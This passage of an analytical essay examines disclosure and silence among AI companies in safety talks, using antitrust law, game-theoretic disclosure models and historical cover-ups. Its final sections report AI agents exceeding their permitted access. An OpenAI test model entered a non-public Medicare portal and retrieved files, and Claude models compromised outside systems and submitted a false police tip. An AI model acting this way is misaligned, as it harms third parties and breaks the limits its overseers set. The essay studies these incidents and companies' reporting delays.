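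The provision on delays goes further. The companies have to notify the Justice Department, but they don't need its approval, and the public can't obtain the notice. The senators filed an earlier version on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It protected only exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a delay. Ten days later, the separate bill also protected the agreement to delay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill.

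The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *S5105* listed Banks as its only cosponsor and showed no votes on it. The House version had nine cosponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*. There seem to be no signs of further progress since then. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

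Felstead also suggests building on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research under a contract, and it limits damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount, for companies that notify the government. It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review. This approach might reassure a judge more than the bill's simple notice, but companies couldn't arrange a contract in time to share an urgent warning.

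### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Ferguson similarly worries about rules that keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

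Safety agreements between AI companies could reduce competition. If three large companies agreed that every powerful model needs $20 million of testing before release, they could afford it, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank couldn't, even if its model were just as safe. A joint pause could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins, by stopping its rivals from catching up.

Supporters of the bill reply that companies of any size could claim its protection. Smaller developers have the most to gain from clear rules, since they can't afford a long legal review every time a researcher wants to call a competitor. They also don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has no start-up members. The requirement to prove good faith should discourage companies from using safety as a cover.

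These replies are persuasive for warnings. A start-up loses nothing by learning that a common type of filter fails, and the warning may save it from an accident, so it would have more reason to object if nobody told it. The replies are less persuasive for standards and pauses, where the companies taking part decide what their absent competitors must spend or how long they must wait. A government or an independent body could hear from those competitors before setting the rules, but it would still need the large companies' test results to set them well.

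### Which silences can competition law excuse?

A company has a sound legal reason not to tell its rivals its future prices, its customers' plans or its launch dates. It also has good reason to refuse a joint pause until the government provides a lawful way to agree on one. Withholding schedules makes it harder to negotiate a slowdown, because the parties can't judge a proposed pace without knowing how fast each of them is moving. A company can say openly that it is withholding its schedule, but antitrust law doesn't excuse lying about it.

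Competition law gives a company very little excuse for hiding a safety flaw, a failed test or a serious incident from the other companies it endangers. Even a report that contains launch dates can go to the government in full, because informing a regulator is not an agreement with a competitor. If the company's lawyer still has concerns, they can use the Frontier Model Forum's channel, provided the company is a member, or accept Woodward's offer of a meeting. A company that has tried none of these and still blames antitrust law probably has another reason for keeping quiet.

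The company with the broken filter has an especially weak case for citing competition law as a reason to stay silent. It came to negotiate a testing period that would delay competing products, and agreeing to that carries far more legal risk than warning that the filters don't work.

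## What can the others infer from a party's silence?

Suppose the rivals finally ask about filters. At the next meeting, each company reports how well its filter held up against its own testers, except the company whose filter is broken, which declines to answer. The rivals may draw an *adverse inference*, treating a party's silence as evidence that the information it withholds is unfavourable to it. Whether they would be right depends on what else could explain the silence. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers.

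### Why would silence give a party away?

Suppose five developers have tested their models and received safety scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where 0 means the safeguards always fail and 1 means they never fail. A standards body knows the five scores but not which developer has which. Every developer wants the body's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. A developer can prove its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*.

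1. If all five stay silent, the body's best estimate for each is the average, 0.5. The developer with 0.9 does better by disclosing.
2. The other four average 0.4, so the developer with 0.7 discloses.
3. The remaining three average 0.3, so the developer with 0.5 discloses.
4. The last two average 0.2, so the developer with 0.3 discloses.
5. Only the developer with 0.1 is still silent, and the body now knows its score anyway.

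This process is called *unravelling*. Each developer can work out in advance where the reasoning ends, so the five rounds of announcements aren't necessary. The same reasoning applies to other scores, because in any silent group whose scores differ, the best member is above the group's average and gains by announcing its score.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. By the same reasoning, a company that says its filter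 stops "at least 60 per cent" of attacks should expect its rivals to assume that it stops exactly 60 per cent.

Grossman's seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyers again, which gives it the strongest motive to mislead them, yet unravelling still happens. So a developer far ahead of everyone else could not rely on its lead to keep its silence from looking bad.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never accepts an estimate below the product's true quality. Since a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average and are never too low, they must be right every time. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is bad, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism."

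Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. Likewise, if a company ran forty safety tests and its report describes twelve, readers should assume that the other twenty-eight went no better than the worst of the twelve.

### What happens if proof is difficult or expensive?

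The five developers couldn't hide because four conditions held:

- the body could check what they disclosed;
- disclosure was free;
- everybody knew that each developer had a score;
- every developer wanted to look as safe as possible.

AI companies rarely meet all four conditions. For example, if the body couldn't check the scores, all five developers could claim 0.9 and the body would learn nothing. Outsiders have the same problem with claims about an unreleased model.

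Grossman suggested that a seller who can't prove a car is reliable can offer a warranty instead, and that buyers will suspect anyone who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise to compensate everyone harmed by a failure of its filter. This might work if the failure led to the theft of a customer database, but not if it led to an epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

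The result also changes if proving a score harms the developer, perhaps because the proof gives rivals a look at the model. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the harm is equivalent to losing 0.1 from the score. Let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosing gives it *t* − 0.1. If it stays silent, the body infers that its score is between 0 and *t* and estimates it at *t*/2. The two are equal when *t* is 0.2, so developers below 0.2 stay silent. If the harm is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, and if the harm is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

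When disclosure is expensive, silence is still a bad sign, but the others can no longer conclude that a silent developer is the worst one. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this finding to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s and applies it to the age of information. If certifying the date of information costs something, parties with recent information certify its date, while those with old information stay silent. So if a company's safety report doesn't say when its tests took place, the tests may well be out of date.

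The body also has to know roughly how much a developer would lose by disclosing. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a firm privately knows both its prospects and its cost of disclosing them, but it can communicate only one thing. So the body can't tell from silence alone whether a developer has a poor score, or has a score of 0.8 but would give away a new safety technique by proving it.

### What if the party may not have tested?

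*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold earnings forecasts even when disclosing them wouldn't help a competitor. Investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

The same can happen with safety tests. Suppose each developer has a test result with probability *p*, and that scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Disclosure is free, but a developer with no result can't prove that it has none. Developers with scores above some threshold *t* disclose, and those below it hide among the untested. The silent developers then fall into two groups:

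- those with a bad result, who make up *p·t* of all developers and have an average score of *t*/2;
- those with no result, who make up 1 − *p* of all developers and would score 1/2 on average.

The body can't tell them apart, so it gives every silent developer the average score of the two groups together:

estimate = [*p·t*²/2 + (1 − *p*)/2] ÷ [*p·t* + (1 − *p*)]

A developer whose score is exactly *t* must do equally well by disclosing and by staying silent, so the estimate has to equal *t*. Multiplying both sides by the second bracket and collecting the terms gives

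*p·t*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

The table shows the solution for 100 developers, rounded to whole developers.

| Chance that a developer has a result (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Silent because they have no result | Silent because they are hiding one | Share of silent developers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
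| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the number of developers hiding a result barely changes. The share of silent developers who are hiding one rises because far fewer have an innocent reason to be silent. A duty to test therefore makes a party's silence more informative, even without a duty to publish the results, as long as the others know that the party has run the tests. Some laws also require reporting.

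Accusing every silent developer of hiding a result would be unfair to many of them. If half of all developers have tested, 71 per cent of the accusations would be false, and even at *p* = 0.9, nearly a third would be. *p* also differs between companies and between tests. A large developer with hundreds of safety staff has probably checked its biological-weapons filter, while a start-up may not have, so silence is stronger evidence that the large developer is hiding a result.

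The body underrates honest developers who haven't tested because other developers hide their results. At *p* = 0.5 it estimates them at 0.41, though their average would be 0.5. They would like to prove that they have no result, but *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) repeats Dye's observation that a firm can't credibly disclose an absence of information. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's test records could sometimes confirm that it has no result.

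A duty to report doesn't stop all firms from hiding information either. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of obeying such a duty, even when they face penalties if caught. But if nearly all firms obey, silence becomes a good sign, because a company that must report every serious failure and reports nothing has probably had none.

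In one example from *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an auditor tells a manager about a value only when it is high, so the manager learns from her silence that it isn't. An evaluator's silence can therefore reassure people if the evaluator always speaks up about serious failures, but not if its contract lets the company block publication.

### When can informed parties still withhold?

A developer may have no reason to disclose a score when the body has only a few decisions to choose from, even if everyone knows the developer has the score and proving it is free. In the five-developer example, every small improvement in the estimate helped, but a body that can only approve or reject a model doesn't reward small improvements.

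*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows the effect with a seller and a buyer, and the same numbers work for a standards body. Suppose the body approves a model if it estimates the model's score to be at least 0.75. Scores are spread evenly up to 1, and every developer whose model scores 0.5 or more proves only that the score is "at least 0.5". The average score in this group is 0.75, so the body approves all of their models. A developer whose model scores 0.95 has no reason to prove more, because the model is already approved. The body also approves a model that scores 0.55, which it would have rejected if it had known the score.

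In a version with an intermediate option, the seller can conceal some weak products by grouping them with the best. The buyer can buy nothing, the product alone, or a bundle of the product and an add-on, and the seller earns half as much from the product alone as from the bundle. In the seller's best outcome, the seller sends the same message for products with a quality between about 0.25 and 0.31 and for those above about 0.69. The message is true of both groups, and their average quality is just high enough for the buyer to take the bundle.

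Shishkin and colleagues find that the same situation also has an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in which the seller reveals everything. Which equilibrium the parties reach depends on how the receiver interprets a vague message. If developers expect the standards body to read "at least 0.5" as 0.5, those above 0.75 will give their exact scores. A standards body should therefore ask for scores and be suspicious of a "pass" reported without one.

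A party may also keep quiet because the listener would use the truth against it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, describe a negotiation in which one side proposes a policy and the other accepts it or keeps things as they are. Suppose there is no testing period now, and a company's ideal is three months. It dislikes six months exactly as much as none, so it would accept anything up to six. If it proves that its ideal is three months, a regulator who wants the longest possible period will propose six, and the company gains nothing from the deal. If it keeps its ideal private, the regulator may propose less for fear of a refusal.

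In this kind of bargaining, Ali and colleagues find equilibria with full disclosure, partial disclosure and no disclosure. The others can therefore infer little from a company's silence about its bargaining limits, and they shouldn't hold that silence against it. This doesn't excuse silence about a failed test, because the test result concerns the danger, not how far the company is willing to compromise.

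A party might even disclose less because the others can find out some of the information for themselves. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) identifies conditions in which a sender makes less information public when checking becomes easier. A company that gives outside testers full access to its model and then publishes a short report isn't necessarily hiding anything.

Finally, the listeners have to notice the silence. Ali and colleagues list naive receivers among the known obstacles to unravelling, along with costs and doubt about whether the sender has evidence. At the original meeting, the rivals could miss the broken filter without being naive, because the subject never came up and the company's silence looked no different from anyone else's. If someone had asked every company directly, each would have had to answer or visibly refuse.

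### Can each party disclose only if the others do?

Some parties would disclose information if they could control how others used it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers to divide it without knowing whether the second has a strong or a weak army. The second could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that information, the first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

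A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes an offer suited to a weak opponent, and the two go to war. Unravelling fails because the second country can't prove its strength without revealing its secret. Similarly, inspectors of a data centre might learn how to break into it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other parties' devices before it acts. The second country's program reveals the state of its army only if the first country's program commits it to offer a fair division and not exploit the weak point.

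They prove that this can support any feasible outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it could get if all the others combined against it. That includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. Without such devices, private information can prevent these outcomes even when the parties are free to disclose it.

If A discloses only when B does, and B only when A does, their two programs could check each other forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which studies programs that cooperate only after verifying that the other will, assumes that every pair reaches a decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead give each program a small chance of cooperating without checking, so the checking eventually ends. A cheat can exploit this, but if the chance is 1 per cent, cheating gains at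 most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

For AI developers, the scheme could cover test results that reveal both a danger and how capable a model is. Each would disclose only if the others did the same and had bound themselves not to use the results to race ahead. It would need demanding conditions:

- each party can prove that what it discloses is true;
- each can read the others' commitments without also reading their secrets;
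- nobody can back out of a commitment after learning what the others know;
- the parties agree on the outcome they are aiming for.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system is transparent enough or can commit itself firmly enough. They suggest that AI agents could one day place copies of themselves in a sealed computer, where the copies would read one another's code and report only their decisions. If a copy tried to carry a secret out, the computer would delete everything inside.

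Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues argue in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) that such schemes may be impractical because agents must reveal their strategies or source code. In their alternative, each agent proposes an action and then says whether it commits to the joint plan, which binds them only if everyone commits. This is simpler, but it only coordinates what the agents do and gives them no way to prove what they know. Leaving such bargains to today's AI also calls for some caution. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports experiments in which language models that could read one another's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

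Companies could approximate the scheme by giving their results to an outsider they all trust, who would release them only after receiving everyone's. A company that refuses to disclose alone may reasonably fear exposing itself while its rivals stay hidden. That fear wouldn't explain refusing a simultaneous exchange as well, so the others would have to look for another reason. But a company with an urgent warning, such as a flaw it has found in everyone's filters, should share it without waiting for something in return.

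### Can the ability to disclose make a party worse off?

An attacker can draw the same inferences from silence as a negotiating partner. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses how hard to strike without knowing the defender's strength. The table gives both sides' payoffs for each choice.

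| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Stays away | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

An attacker who knows nothing expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

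Now the defender acquires an AI adviser that wants to help it and can publicly prove whether the defender is strong. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. When the defender is weak, the adviser stays silent. But the attacker knows the adviser would have spoken up for a strong defender, so it infers from the silence that the defender is weak. It launches a major attack, and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

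The adviser made no mistake in either case. The defender was safer when nobody could prove its strength, because the attacker could then infer nothing from silence. A binding promise never to comment would bring the payoff back to 2, provided the adviser made it before knowing whether the defender was strong.

The same could happen if governments with good defences against AI-driven hacking published the evidence. Attackers would learn which governments had stayed quiet. The governments could avoid this by sharing their results only with one another or agreeing beforehand that none would publish.

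Confidentiality doesn't always solve the problem. In a second game, the adviser speaks only to the defender, but the defender's payoff still falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects a better-informed opponent and changes its move. Mattsson and colleagues built both games to prove that such losses are possible, so the games can't show how common they are.

### When is an adverse inference fair?

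The others can fairly hold a party's silence against it if all of these are true:

1. Somebody has asked the party, or it had a clear duty to raise the matter itself.
2. It almost certainly has the answer.
3. It could give the answer in a form that the others can check, without much cost or danger.
4. It isn't following a rule of silence that it announced before it knew the answer.

Before relying on the inference, the others should ask why the party won't answer and offer a safer way to answer, such as showing the result to one trusted expert. If one of the four conditions is doubtful, silence may still justify a lower estimate, as it does in Dye's model, but it doesn't justify assuming that the party is hiding the worst.

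Even a fair inference from silence is only a judgement about probabilities. It can justify asking for a longer testing period or an independent test, but it can't establish that the party acted in bad faith. It may also be badly wrong, as the United States' inference about Iraq's weapons was in 2003.

At the original meeting, the rivals had no grounds to infer anything from the silence of the company with the broken filter, because nobody had asked it about the filter. If they ask and the company won't answer, they should stop assuming that the filters work and withdraw their proposal for a short testing period. They know that a company of its size will have tested a filter against biological weapons, and it could say whether the filter holds without describing the trick.

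## What happened when parties hid a shared danger?

A warning can come months late because the party responsible did not notice the danger, or because it noticed and said nothing. Only the second is withholding. Officials and reporters usually give one figure for the whole delay, so separating slow detection from slow disclosure means working through the dates.

The best-documented cases involve weapons, nuclear power and disease, where investigators have had decades to establish who knew what. The AI cases are recent and caused far less harm, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies themselves.

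### How did the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons?

The Soviet Union had a clearer duty than any party to today's AI talks. It had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, and was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises. The treaty took effect in 1975 without inspections. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that became the cover for a huge weapons programme.

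On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed meat from infected animals. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Rumours reached the West through Russian émigrés within months. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation, and the Soviet government answered with the story about the meat. The story was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock in that region, and some Western scientists still believed it when Soviet doctors came to the United States to present it in 1988.

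Insiders did the most to expose the secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. His account led the American and British governments to confront Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and their experts visited four Soviet sites the following January. In May 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in a newspaper interview that the military had caused it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States that year and described the programme in much more detail. By his account, workers had run a drying machine without an exhaust filter and noticed the mistake within hours, so late detection would explain almost none of the 13-year delay.

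The other governments did little in public and never took a formal complaint to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Americans and British kept their 1990 confrontation quiet, probably in part because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev or upset other arms control talks. For a while, they helped keep the secret they had discovered from the treaty's other members.

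### What changed after Chernobyl and SARS?

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radiation on a worker's shoes. The Swedes checked their own reactor first, then looked at the winds and asked Moscow. Soviet officials initially said they knew of no accident, but that evening, less than three days after the explosion, state television read out a short statement acknowledging it.

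No treaty in force clearly required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident, though there was an argument from the *Corfu Channel* judgment that it had to. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it the same day. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that is or may be affected by an accident, and to say what happened, when and where.

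The Swedish monitors revealed the accident within three days, but they couldn't show what had caused it. In August 1986, Soviet experts gave the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna an account that many listeners found surprisingly frank, although it put most of the blame on the plant's operators. A full explanation came only in 1992, six years after the explosion, when the agency's advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. Soviet engineers had seen in tests in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction instead of slowing it.

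A disease outbreak is harder to detect from abroad. The first known patient with SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, fell ill in China's Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. The World Health Organization's binding rules, the International Health Regulations, then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not specifically require China to report SARS. China's secrecy rules also discouraged officials from discussing an outbreak before the health ministry had announced it.

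On 10 February 2003, the World Health Organization's Beijing office received an email about a contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. China's health ministry confirmed an outbreak the next day and reported 305 cases and five deaths. That was 87 days after the first case, but much of the delay arose because doctors needed time to recognise that scattered cases of pneumonia were one new disease. By late January, provincial experts had described it in a report marked top secret, so officials withheld what they knew for about two weeks. Even that delay mattered, because later in February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

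Beijing's silence is harder to excuse. In early April the health minister said the capital had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to broadcasters that one military hospital alone had 60, and *Time* magazine published his account. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's count from 37 to 339. SARS eventually killed 774 people worldwide.

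Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. A country must now notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The organisation may also use unofficial reports, such as the email of February 2003, and ask the country to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to reply. The new rules haven't ended the delays. On 1 January 2020, the organisation asked China about reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

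### How did other governments misread Iraq's silence?

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons. Iraq denied ever making biological weapons. United Nations inspectors found in its import records that it had bought far more growth medium, which feeds bacteria, than its hospitals could use. The excess came to tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan, it admitted loading them into bombs and missiles.

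The Security Council therefore had good reason for suspicion when it adopted Resolution 1441 in November 2002. The resolution gave Iraq 30 days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December, but they left old questions unanswered. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said an Iraqi air force document suggested that about 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for. He also said Iraq couldn't prove its claim that it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991.

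The American government read these gaps as concealment. Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that nobody should "jump to the conclusion" that the unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he didn't rule it out. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

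Iraq had got rid of the evidence along with the weapons. When it finally gave a largely true answer, nobody could check it, so one of the conditions for drawing a fair inference from its silence was not met. An AI company that quietly repairs a dangerous flaw and deletes the test records could face a similar problem. Its claim that the flaw is gone might be true, but its rivals would have no way to know.

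### Did AI companies break promises about safety testing?

Two early disputes about AI were about what the companies had promised. In November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit in England, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He named leading developers that had agreed to give Britain's testing body, which became the AI Safety Institute, deeper access. The government never published the text of an agreement.

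In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the UK AI Safety Institute access to the models they were about to release, and that Anthropic had not given it access before its March release. Google DeepMind had allowed some early testing. In their published replies, the companies didn't deny that they had agreed to something, which suggests at least a verbal understanding. But without a written agreement, nobody could say whether a company had promised to submit every model or only to cooperate in some way. The institute imposed no penalty and kept negotiating, and Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model that June.

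In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House in writing that they would publish reports on their significant new models, including safety test results. Google made further commitments on openness at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. The company published a short report on 16 April, but outside experts complained that it had too little detail for them to judge the risks.

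Google defended the delay by saying that the March release was only experimental and that it would publish a full report when the model became generally available. That may be consistent with its promises, which didn't define a release. But waiting does little to serve the purpose of a safety report, because people could already use and misuse the model during those 22 days. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it had honoured them.

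Neither dispute shows that a company hid a specific danger. The British testers lacked access, and the readers of Google's report lacked results that may have been reassuring. But Google's critics could see within days that something was missing, because they knew a report was due. In the British case, even establishing that the tests hadn't happened took months and relied on unnamed sources.

### Why did Australia learn of the Medicare breach so late?

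In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), citing the company's statement, reports that one task was to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. After having trouble finding the figure, the model got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI and the government both say it reached no patient records.

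Whether this was a hack is still disputed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that an analysis by the cybersecurity news site The Record found that the portal allowed guest access and may have answered some of the model's requests as designed. But guest access alone would not explain everything in the fuller account that OpenAI published after that analysis.

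OpenAI had a strong moral reason to warn the government quickly, because anyone else who found the same hole could have used it. It is less clear that the company had a legal duty to do so. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November, companies could still decide whether to disclose such incidents, though Australia has since accepted a recommendation to make reporting compulsory.

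Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of an 84-day delay, from 18 June to 10 September. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents a minister tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a search through billions of test and training runs. OpenAI therefore took roughly eight weeks to detect the incident and another 29 days to disclose it.

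OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The wait did not produce a reliable account, which weakens that explanation. In the email it eventually sent, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, Information Age reported. Less than three weeks later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI could have sent a rough warning in August and corrected it afterwards. The agency could then have started closing the security hole a month earlier.

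Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a simpler explanation to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that staff should have gone to ministers straight away. The company now notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened, and Kwon said it had reported a newer incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. If it could do that in October, most of the 29-day delay in August and September was probably avoidable.

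Australia also added to the delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency dealt with it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The government had not noticed the intrusion itself, and its inquiry will also examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

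Albanese made the breach public after speaking to Sam Altman by phone. His government closed the portal, set up a taskforce and said it would look into criminal liability (Associated Press, *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing Australian coverage, reported that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI would be found to have broken the law.

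### How quickly did Anthropic report its own incidents?

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form, claiming that it might have information and had seen someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

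According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. It published a report on 9 October. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, without separating the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip from the nine days it then took to tell them.

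The total delay was 81 days, almost the same as in the Medicare case. But Anthropic told the police nine days after learning of its incident, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. This difference shouldn't count too heavily in Anthropic's favour, because a false tip takes less investigation than an intrusion into a government server. The website had also marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

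The 72 days point to a different problem, that Anthropic didn't know what its models were doing on other people's websites. It had started a review of cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On the first day of the review, Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that Claude may have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. A week later it disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

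That was quick reporting, but the search had missed other incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's private information. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic notified the victim and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate all four cases. The police tip and other cases involving government websites came to light only later in September. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported that Claude had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

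White House officials responded to the October report the day it came out, saying they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved in the incidents it reported, and said some of them had asked it not to. Victims may also want an incident kept quiet, even when others could learn from it.

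### Which of these parties owed the truth to others in talks?

The Soviet Union and Iraq broke explicit duties to other governments. The Soviet case is the closest to bad faith in negotiations, because Soviet diplomats gave another treaty member a false explanation while the members were meeting to review the treaty. Iraq owed its declaration to the Security Council, which had imposed the duty, so its case is less like a negotiation. Chernobyl and the first weeks of SARS involved no such talks. They were failures to warn, and the clearest written duties to warn came afterwards.

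Among the AI cases, Google had made its promises to governments at or around safety summits. The companies in the British dispute had too, but their promises were much vaguer. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare portal, were not negotiating with anybody. They were owed a warning because a company's model had interfered with their systems, whether or not the company took part in safety talks.

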